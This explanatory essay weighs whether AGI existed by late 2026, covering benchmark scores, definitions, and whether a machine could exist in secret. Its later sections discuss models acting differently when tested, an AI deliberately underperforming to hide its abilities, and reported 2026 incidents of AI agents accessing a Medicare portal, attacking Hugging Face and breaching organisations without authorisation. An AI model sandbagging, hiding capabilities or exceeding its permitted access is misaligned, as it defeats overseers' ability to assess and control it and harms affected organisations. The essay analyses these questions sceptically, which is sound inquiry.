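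Some people count an ability as soon as any machine has it, while others require one system to have all the abilities. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that, by OpenAI's own account, a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore not evidence that Astra could have produced it.

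The definition of AGI used here leaves out physical work, as *A Definition of AGI* does. If it included physical tasks such as cooking dinner and mending a pipe, nobody would claim that an AGI already exists.

Learning on the job may matter most. Someone who can't translate Hungarian today could learn to in a few years, and a new assistant in an accountant's office gets better over her first months. A language model usually stops learning when its training ends. After that, it can use new information only while the text is in its input, though a program can save notes and add them to later inputs.

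### The case that AGI is here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had moved from narrow to general intelligence. Earlier programs did one job each, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which only played chess. The new models could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and pictures as well as text. Most importantly, a user could describe a new task in ordinary words and the model would make a competent attempt, even if its designers had never thought of that task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was general-purpose although later machines were far faster and more reliable.

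Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models of 2023 invented court cases and made simple mistakes in arithmetic. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) compared their claim that AGI already existed to a long series of overexcited predictions, such as Marvin Minsky's in the 1960s, when he apparently believed that a summer's work could solve computer vision. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing machines that people could already use, so past forecasting errors don't refute their claim. A better reply is that those machines, though general, could not match a competent adult at most things.

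That reply is harder to make against the models of 2026. Early in the year *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Johnson, writing for the university, summarises their case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. We judge that individual people have general intelligence from what they say and do.
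2. No person is free of error or able to do everything, so general intelligence can't require either.
3. Judged in the same way, language models do as well as people. They can hold a conversation, win gold medals at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
4. So if individual people have general intelligence, language models have it too.

Chen and his colleagues also describe a higher, superhuman level, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They don't claim that language models have reached it, and few people have.

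Some who argue that such a system already exists answer objections by comparing language models with people. They respond to the objection that the models confidently state falsehoods by noting that people have false memories. They answer the objection that the models have no bodies by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without anyone doubting his intelligence.

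The third step is the weakest, because passing an exam can be weaker evidence of wider ability in a machine than in a person. If a student passes a medical exam, we assume she also knows many related things that the exam didn't cover, because those abilities usually come together in people, but they may not in a machine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this point themselves about the models of 2023, which could pass law and medical exams after training narrowly tuned to such questions, but were not fully qualified to practise.

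### The case against

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and his colleagues that AGI has always meant flexible competence in new situations, and that high scores on well-known tests don't establish it. They add that language models only approximate intelligence statistically.

If AGI is defined by performance, the complaint about statistics is weak. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already distinguished critics who require an AGI to have a particular construction as well as pass the test from critics who predict that a machine with the wrong construction will fail it. Only a prediction of failure bears on whether a machine can do what people do. The complaint about new situations includes such a prediction, so it is stronger than the complaint about statistics.

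Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that using the same tests to build and judge a system is circular. This isn't always a problem. Driving instructors teach the manoeuvres that examiners will ask for, and a learner who passes can do them. But her pass is weak evidence of how she will drive in a snowstorm. So the force of Salvaggio's objection also depends on how well a machine copes with something new.

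### Astra and the unfamiliar games

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed its test ARC-AGI-3 to measure this. Each player gets a series of turn-based games without instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Each comes from a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. In the other, which uses OpenAI's own memory features, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so it could keep using earlier work.

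OpenAI's memory features affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the memory features and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and maximum effort.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But the human players could remember their earlier moves, so OpenAI's harness is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing models. News reports often mixed up scores from the two. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on OpenAI's harness with an earlier model's 7.8 per cent on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over that earlier model,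 GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize also counted moves to measure how much experience a player needs to learn a game. It compared Astra with the median person who completed each level. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than that person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

These results count strongly against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen. They don't prove that Astra is an AGI, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike the busy office an assistant might work in, the games are small closed worlds with fixed goals, where the same move in the same position always has the same effect.

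The two scores also show how an able system can go unrecognised. Anyone who tested Astra only with the standard harness would have thought it much worse than people at these games. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports an even larger effect with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from a published 30.16 per cent to 99.95 per cent with Strands Agents' own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it needs independent confirmation. But a low score from a poor set-up is weak evidence that a system lacks ability.

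### Mathematics, research and ordinary work

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that almost no adult could solve. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the lower score doesn't show that Astra is worse than people at using a computer. Testing this would require giving ordinary adults the same tasks.

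Open-ended research is harder for machines than problems with definite answers. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two projects are a small sample, and both models are older than Astra. Most adults couldn't have done this research either, so the rejections are better evidence against a smarter-than-human system than against an AGI.

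They do fit what Marcus (2026) expects. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he found the model impressive but suspected that it would do best where answers can be checked and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols. In the ARC games, Astra wrote itself compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were and what each control did, and Marcus took this as vindication. He now thinks the key question is how robust that ability is.

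*A Definition of AGI* offers a systematic way to look for gaps by dividing human thinking into ten abilities, worth ten points each, and testing a machine on all of them. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points for reasoning about new problems, and none for storing long-term memories. The memory tests include recalling the name of someone the machine met the day before and producing a balance sheet in the format its user explained earlier in the week.

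According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the strength of this method is that psychologists had fixed the list of abilities in advance, so a machine cannot pass by excelling at a convenient few. It is less clear whether a machine passes if it performs only when prompted. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a machine with no lasting memory could lose only ten points, and he doubts that we should call such a machine generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that a machine could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia, and recommends reporting all ten results.

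Saved notes and very long prompts can partly make up for missing memory. *A Definition of AGI* describes them as workarounds that fail when a task builds up over days or weeks. A definition based on performance, however, allows workarounds if they work. An adult with a poor memory and a good notebook can be an excellent employee. Astra's results show that memory features can be enough for a game, but learning a job over several months is much harder to test.

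By the definition used here, Astra is at or above the level of an ordinary adult in mathematics and, with the right harness, in learning unfamiliar games. There is much less evidence that it, or any other model, can learn an unfamiliar job and become as dependable as an ordinary employee. The evidence at the end of 2026 therefore better supports the answer "not yet", which is close to the "almost" of One Useful Thing. But an AGI has to perform *virtually* any cognitive task, and careful people could disagree about how many failures "virtually" allows.

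### When a machine can do it, it stops counting

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus and other critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. But when Huang made his announcement, Marcus used a list of ten tasks he had drawn up for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had agreed that a machine able to do eight would be strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two of them. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) also reports him as saying that Astra falls below conventional definitions of AGI.

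Most adults could do some of the ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Three others are writing a prize-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. A machine may fail only two tasks, so to pass it must do at least one of these three. Hardly anyone could do that, so failing the test is weak evidence against AGI, though passing would be strong evidence for it.

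AI researchers have complained for decades that people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. They call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said in the 1970s that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Chess is the usual example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion in 1997. People then rightly stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence, because they had learned that a machine could win by searching through enormous numbers of positions. They could change their minds about whether chess required general intelligence without changing their idea of what general intelligence is.

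The history of the ARC tests is similar. On the first version, OpenAI's models went from 0 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a model called o3 then scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. François Chollet, who created the tests, has at least set an end point for this process, saying that AGI will be here when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. New tests don't change that end point, because they check whether such tasks remain.

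Suppose a sceptic takes Tesler's joke seriously and stops calling any ability "intelligent" once a machine has it. No machine could then ever count as an AGI. Nobody could refute her premise that none has existed, and her conclusion that nobody can build one would follow immediately. But both claims would only describe how she uses a word, and they would remain true even if a machine could do every job in the country.

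A very loose definition makes it too easy to refute the premise that no AGI has existed. If an AGI needs only to attempt a wide range of tasks posed in words, however badly, the premise has been false since the first large language models. If one billion-dollar app is enough, a single lucky product could refute it. Neither case would show whether machines can match people.

The linguist Emily Bender rejects the terms of the debate, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the phrase "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that its inventors needed a label to attract funding. She is right that programs for playing chess, predicting protein shapes and translating text have little in common. But a word can group things by what they do, however they work. "Timepiece" covers both sundials and quartz watches because both tell the time. "AGI" can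 be meaningful in the same way, as long as people say what the machine has to do.

Here is how the main standards compare:

| Standard for AGI | Have machines met it? |
|---|---|
| A briefly successful billion-dollar app (Huang) | Yes, according to Huang |
| Competence at most tasks posed in words (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, they said in 2023 |
| Human-level conversation and expert problem-solving (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, they said in 2026 |
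| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult (*A Definition of AGI*) | No for GPT-5, which scored 57% |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | ARC Prize doesn't claim so |
| Eight of ten tasks, as strong evidence (Marcus and Brundage) | No, one or two by Marcus's estimate |

### Firms and markets

Some people think firms and markets are smarter-than-human systems that have existed for centuries. The novelist Charles Stross, for example, has described corporations as very old and very slow AIs.

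Firms and markets can do things that no single person can. Thousands of specialists at an aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, although none of them understands all of it. A market can combine knowledge that nobody has gathered in one place. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

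Markets can also react quickly. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up on 28 January 1986. By the end of that day, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had fallen about 12 per cent, while those of the other main contractors had fallen 2 or 3 per cent. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters. This is one striking case, and markets have also made very large mistakes, such as the dot-com bubble.

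A smarter-than-human system has to outperform the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and neither firms nor markets do that. A market can set a price for wheat, but it can't diagnose a patient or write a letter. Firms are more versatile, because a manager can give each task to whoever does it best. But they gain most from their size when work can be divided into parts, and much work can't be. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on the moves in an internet chess game against Garry Kasparov, and Kasparov won. The software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because somebody has to train them and everyone has more colleagues to consult.

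Even a firm that met the definition wouldn't settle the question about machines, because most of its thinking takes place in human brains and it would stop if all the people went home. Firms do suggest that organisation can add ability, as do brains, whose parts aren't intelligent on their own. But the firms we know don't show that machines could replace the people in them.

Firms show that a physical system can achieve more than any one brain. If engineers built one AGI at the level of an ordinary adult, they could run thousands of copies and organise them like a company. The result would be a machine system that could do much of what companies do better than individuals. Huang put the odds of 100,000 agents building Nvidia at zero, so he was saying that the agents he already called AGI are nowhere near this.

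### If the premise is false, or true only on some definitions

If an AGI already exists, the argument from past absence fails, because people have built one. A sceptic could still make the same argument against the possibility of smarter-than-human systems, but it would rest on a much shorter record, since researchers have only recently had machines good enough to make a serious attempt.

If the premise is true only on stricter definitions, the sceptic can keep it by choosing one of them, but this weakens the rest of her argument. The stricter the definition, the harder it is to believe the effort premise, that past attempts would probably have produced an AGI by now if one were feasible. Nobody should have expected seventy years of research to produce a machine that writes prize-winning novels and makes Nobel-calibre discoveries, so its absence in 2026 is very weak evidence about whether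 one is feasible.

Seventy years of failure would be more informative under a looser definition, but machines have already met the loosest ones. The sceptic needs a standard that no machine has met, even though seventy years would have been ample time to meet it. Her best choice is probably matching an ordinary adult at virtually any cognitive task. The machines of 2026 may still fail that standard, but they fail at far fewer tasks than the machines of 2023 did. That makes it harder for her to defend the similarity premise, that future attempts will resemble past ones in the respects that matter.

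## Whether such a system could exist in secret

The machines whose status people dispute are all publicly known, but the premise that no AGI has existed could also be false because of a machine the public doesn't know about. The newsletter writer silverjaanus gives the popular version of this idea in *14.1 Would we know if AGI is already born?*, saying that an AGI may already exist and that people would probably not find out until it had secured its own survival. An AGI that did this well, silverjaanus writes, "leaves behind no traces that people would recognise."

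An AGI could be secret because its makers are hiding it, because it is hiding itself, or because it arose outside any publicly known project.

| Kind of secret | What would have to be true | Traces to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Its makers hide it | A company or government has the machine, a reason to keep quiet, and staff who don't talk | Rumours, researchers who stop publishing, discoveries nobody can account for |
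| It hides itself | It holds back consistently and has something to gain by it | Odd test results, unexplained computing work, network traffic |
| It arose outside any known project | Somebody had the ideas and the equipment without attracting attention | Chip orders, electricity use, large sums of money |

### When finding nothing is evidence

Finding no trace of a hidden AGI counts against its existence if such a machine would sometimes give itself away. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general rule.

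A lack of evidence for something may count only slightly against its existence. Yudkowsky gives the example of gaps in the fossil record in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Very few animals leave fossils, so failing to find one midway between two species is only weak evidence that they have no common ancestor.

Suppose, for illustration, that before anyone looks, there is a 1 per cent chance that a hidden AGI exists. Then, of 10,000 imagined worlds, 100 contain a hidden AGI and 9,900 don't. If nobody ever reports a false trace, a search finds no trace in any of the 9,900 worlds without one. The number of the other 100 worlds in which it also finds no trace depends on how well the AGIs hide.

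| Chance that a hidden AGI escapes notice | Hidden AGIs among the worlds with no trace | Probability of a hidden AGI after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 50 of 9,950 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10 of 9,910 | 0.1% |

A lack of traces can't refute the existence of a perfectly hidden AGI, but it doesn't support it either. Someone who believes in such a system still needs a reason for the initial 1 per cent.

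A search that finds nothing changes which kind of hidden AGI is most likely. Imagine 10,000 possible worlds, 100 of which contain a hidden AGI. In 20 of those 100, the AGI hides perfectly, and in each of the other 80 it has a one in ten chance of escaping the search. If the search finds nothing, about 28 worlds with a hidden AGI remain among 9,928, so the probability of a hidden AGI falls from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Perfect hiders now make up 20 of the 28, compared with 20 of the 100 before. Someone who still believes in a hidden AGI may therefore imagine one that is ever better at hiding, but a perfectly hidden AGI is hardly more probable than it was before the search.

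*The epistemology of absence-based inference* uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's idea of epistemic coverage. Roughly, you have coverage of a subject if the sources you rely on would report most of what happens in it and wouldn't report things that hadn't happened. A regular newspaper reader can safely conclude that the prime minister didn't resign yesterday, but not that nobody in a distant village lost a cat. The public's coverage of AI is very good for product launches, patchy for unreleased models, and poor for secret military work.

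### If its makers are hiding it

In September 2023 an anonymous account named Jimmy Apples posted that AGI had "been achieved internally", meaning at OpenAI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* recounts that Sam Altman echoed the claim on Reddit a week later, then edited his comment to say he was joking. Rumours like this circulate whether or not they are true, so they are weak evidence. This one has also become less plausible, because GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, still got no points for long-term memory on the tests in *A Definition of AGI*. If the rumour was true, OpenAI kept an AGI to itself for years while it competed against strong rivals with much weaker models.

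A gap of months is much easier to believe, and 2026 provided an example. OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training a new internal model on 28 August. Eleven days later it announced the model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*, the company described the model as more capable than anything it had released. By 21 September OpenAI credited the model with solving more than 100 long-standing open problems, a pace that had surprised its own mathematicians.

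On 6 October, OpenAI published a large collection of the model's results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and said it was still working to release the model responsibly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families, from about 4,000 problems. Computers have checked many of the proofs, but the claims as a whole had not been independently verified, and OpenAI gave no release date for the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't identify it as the mathematics model.

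The public therefore knew of the model within two weeks of the start of its training, but had no access to it for more than five. An AGI would be secret only if the public did not know it existed, and AI companies seem keen to prevent that. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points a fixed distance apart, and in August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances, one of them from an unreleased research version of a model. Such announcements attract customers, investors and staff.

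Publicly announced results don't show how often companies keep results secret. A company might stay silent to avoid regulation, or to use a model for its own research before competitors know what is possible. A model can also be partly secret. If a company publishes a model's proofs but doesn't release the model, outsiders can read the proofs but can't test whether the model could do an accountant's job for six months. If a secret AGI exists in 2026, it is most likely a well-known model whose full range of abilities only its developer can test. A sceptic who relies on the public record should therefore treat it as some months out of date.

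Staff are the main obstacle to keeping such a system secret for longer. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how quickly news of one project reached a competitor. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had a breakthrough on related equations on 15 August. By 1 September, OpenAI had heard mistaken rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics.

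Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any given year. With 1,000 such people, the secret has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three. With 20 people, it has a 98 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 62 per cent chance of lasting 24. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is often untrue, but the calculation shows why secrets known to few people last so much longer than those known to many.

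Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a new encryption method in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Few people needed to know about it, and the work required no factory. Three academics in the United States published the same method in 1977, so the secrecy kept it from the rest of the world for only four years.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* observes that the organisers hid it from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and predicts that the Chinese government would likewise find out about a secret American AGI. Soviet evidence came from scientific journals as well as spies. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing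 on nuclear fission. He had good coverage of physics journals, so the absence of papers was strong evidence, and he wrote to Stalin that the physicists were probably working on a bomb.

If OpenAI or Google had an AGI, its electricity use would do little to reveal it. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, lists Colossus 2 as the largest data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, which is roughly the average demand of 800,000 American homes. Nobody could hide a data centre that size, but a company would build the same one for its ordinary models, so its existence is not evidence of a secret AGI.

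Running a very capable model also does not always take enough computing to stand out from a company's other work. OpenAI used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computation on the Navier–Stokes problem, but the average result in its October collection took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of those results came from one agent answering one prompt.

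Outside scrutiny can make such secrets harder to keep. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* that OpenAI's new mathematics advisers take no pay from the company and may criticise it in public. But they assess results that OpenAI chooses to share, so they can't say much about what it withholds.

### If it is hiding itself

Models sometimes behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested, so a low test score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

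Hiding general intelligence would be far harder than doing badly on one test. The system would have to hold back on nearly every kind of task, in every copy, for as long as the secret lasted. It would also have to do so during training, which keeps adjusting the model to perform better. And it would need a goal that hiding served. None of this is impossible, but a system could fail at any part of it.

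The traces that could reveal such a system depend on where it runs. On its makers' own computers, it would use chips and electricity that they already pay for, so only its behaviour or inner workings could give it away. Anywhere else, it would need other people's equipment, and silverjaanus concedes that this would be hard to hide on ordinary devices. A leading model takes up several terabytes, and if it were running across millions of home computers and phones, it could take hours to produce a single sentence. The devices would also get hot and slow, leading their owners to ask why.

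Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long unauthorised activity by AI systems can go unnoticed. One involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Activity | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI system's access to a Medicare portal | June | August | September (Australian government) |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, though not whose agents they were |
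| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage. Those for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The delays all lasted from days to a few months. The list may make detection look quicker than it is, because it can't include incidents that nobody has noticed yet.

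But these delays don't show that an AGI could stay hidden for years. If a secret has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each month, it has about an even chance of lasting three months, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting two years. The monthly risk probably falls over time, because badly kept secrets come out first, so this calculation underestimates how long the best-kept secrets last. A secret that has already lasted a year may well last another. Even so, weeks of concealment are poor evidence that a secret is likely to last for years.

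The incidents were also much narrower than a hidden AGI would be. Each involved specific actions against specific targets, and a brief lapse can easily go unnoticed among billions of ordinary computer operations. A general intelligence pursuing its own goals would have to keep computing and acting on the world, so people would have new chances to notice it every day.

A system can also go unnoticed while leaving traces. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). This evidence existed during the attack, but the right people hadn't looked at it.

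### The claim that there would be no traces

silverjaanus defends the claim that a hidden AGI would leave no recognisable traces by imagining a being a thousand times smarter than people and pointing out that we only guard against what we can imagine. This is a fair warning against certainty. But a system only has to match ordinary adults to count as AGI, and ordinary adults who try to hide large operations often get caught. The argument requires a system far smarter than people, which would probably have been less capable, and worse at hiding, at some earlier stage.

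silverjaanus also suggests some things that a hidden AGI might do, such as trading on financial markets and nudging people to build more data centres. If it did, there would be effects to see. The trouble is that people already trade and build data centres for profit, so neither activity favours the hidden machine unless it goes beyond what profit would explain.

The same post repeats the speculation that models make foolish mistakes on purpose to seem less clever, and mentions ChatGPT's failure to count the letter r in "strawberry". A simpler explanation is that language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes spelling unusually hard for them. If good answers count as a hidden AGI's real ability and bad answers as its pretence, any mixture of answers fits the theory, so neither kind is evidence for it.

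A hidden system would also have to choose between using its abilities and keeping them secret. Britain faced this problem in the Second World War, when it was reading German messages. Commanders sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft to "discover" a convoy they already knew about, so that the Germans would have another explanation for the attack. Such cover stories work for a while, but each use of the secret needs a new one. A machine that never acted on its intelligence could avoid the problem, but it is very hard to say what it would gain by hiding.

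### If it arose outside any known project

AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* considers what would happen if many people could build an AGI, which might become possible if individuals had access to far more computing power. If many people could build one, nobody could keep track of every attempt. How close we are to this depends on how much computation an AGI requires, which is unknown.

The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can in practice do around 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year. A secret project as large as those runs would therefore need roughly 40,000 H100s for a year. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $1.2 billion, and with cooling they would draw over 50 megawatts. A government could pay for that and put it on a military site, where heavy electricity use would attract little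 attention. A private group would have to explain itself to its chip suppliers, power company and funders.

Hardware purchases are a much better clue to an unknown project than to a secret one at OpenAI or Google, because large AI companies are expected to buy many chips. An order for 40,000 chips from a company with no known AI work would need explaining. The lack of any public sign of such a project is therefore fairly good evidence that no private one of that size exists, but weaker evidence that no military one does.

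Connecting computers doesn't make them intelligent, any more than connecting telephones did, so adding more computers to the internet would not produce the AGI that some people imagine emerging there without anyone building it. Evolution shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers train language models by correcting them an enormous number of times. No comparable process has trained the internet as a whole to think.

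A small private project is harder to rule out. If a better method could produce an AGI with a thousandth of the computation of today's largest runs, about 40 chips would be enough. They would fit in one room, and nobody outside would have reason to notice them. But the group would have had to find a method that tens of thousands of other researchers, many with far better equipment, had missed, and those researchers would have another chance to find it every month they kept looking.
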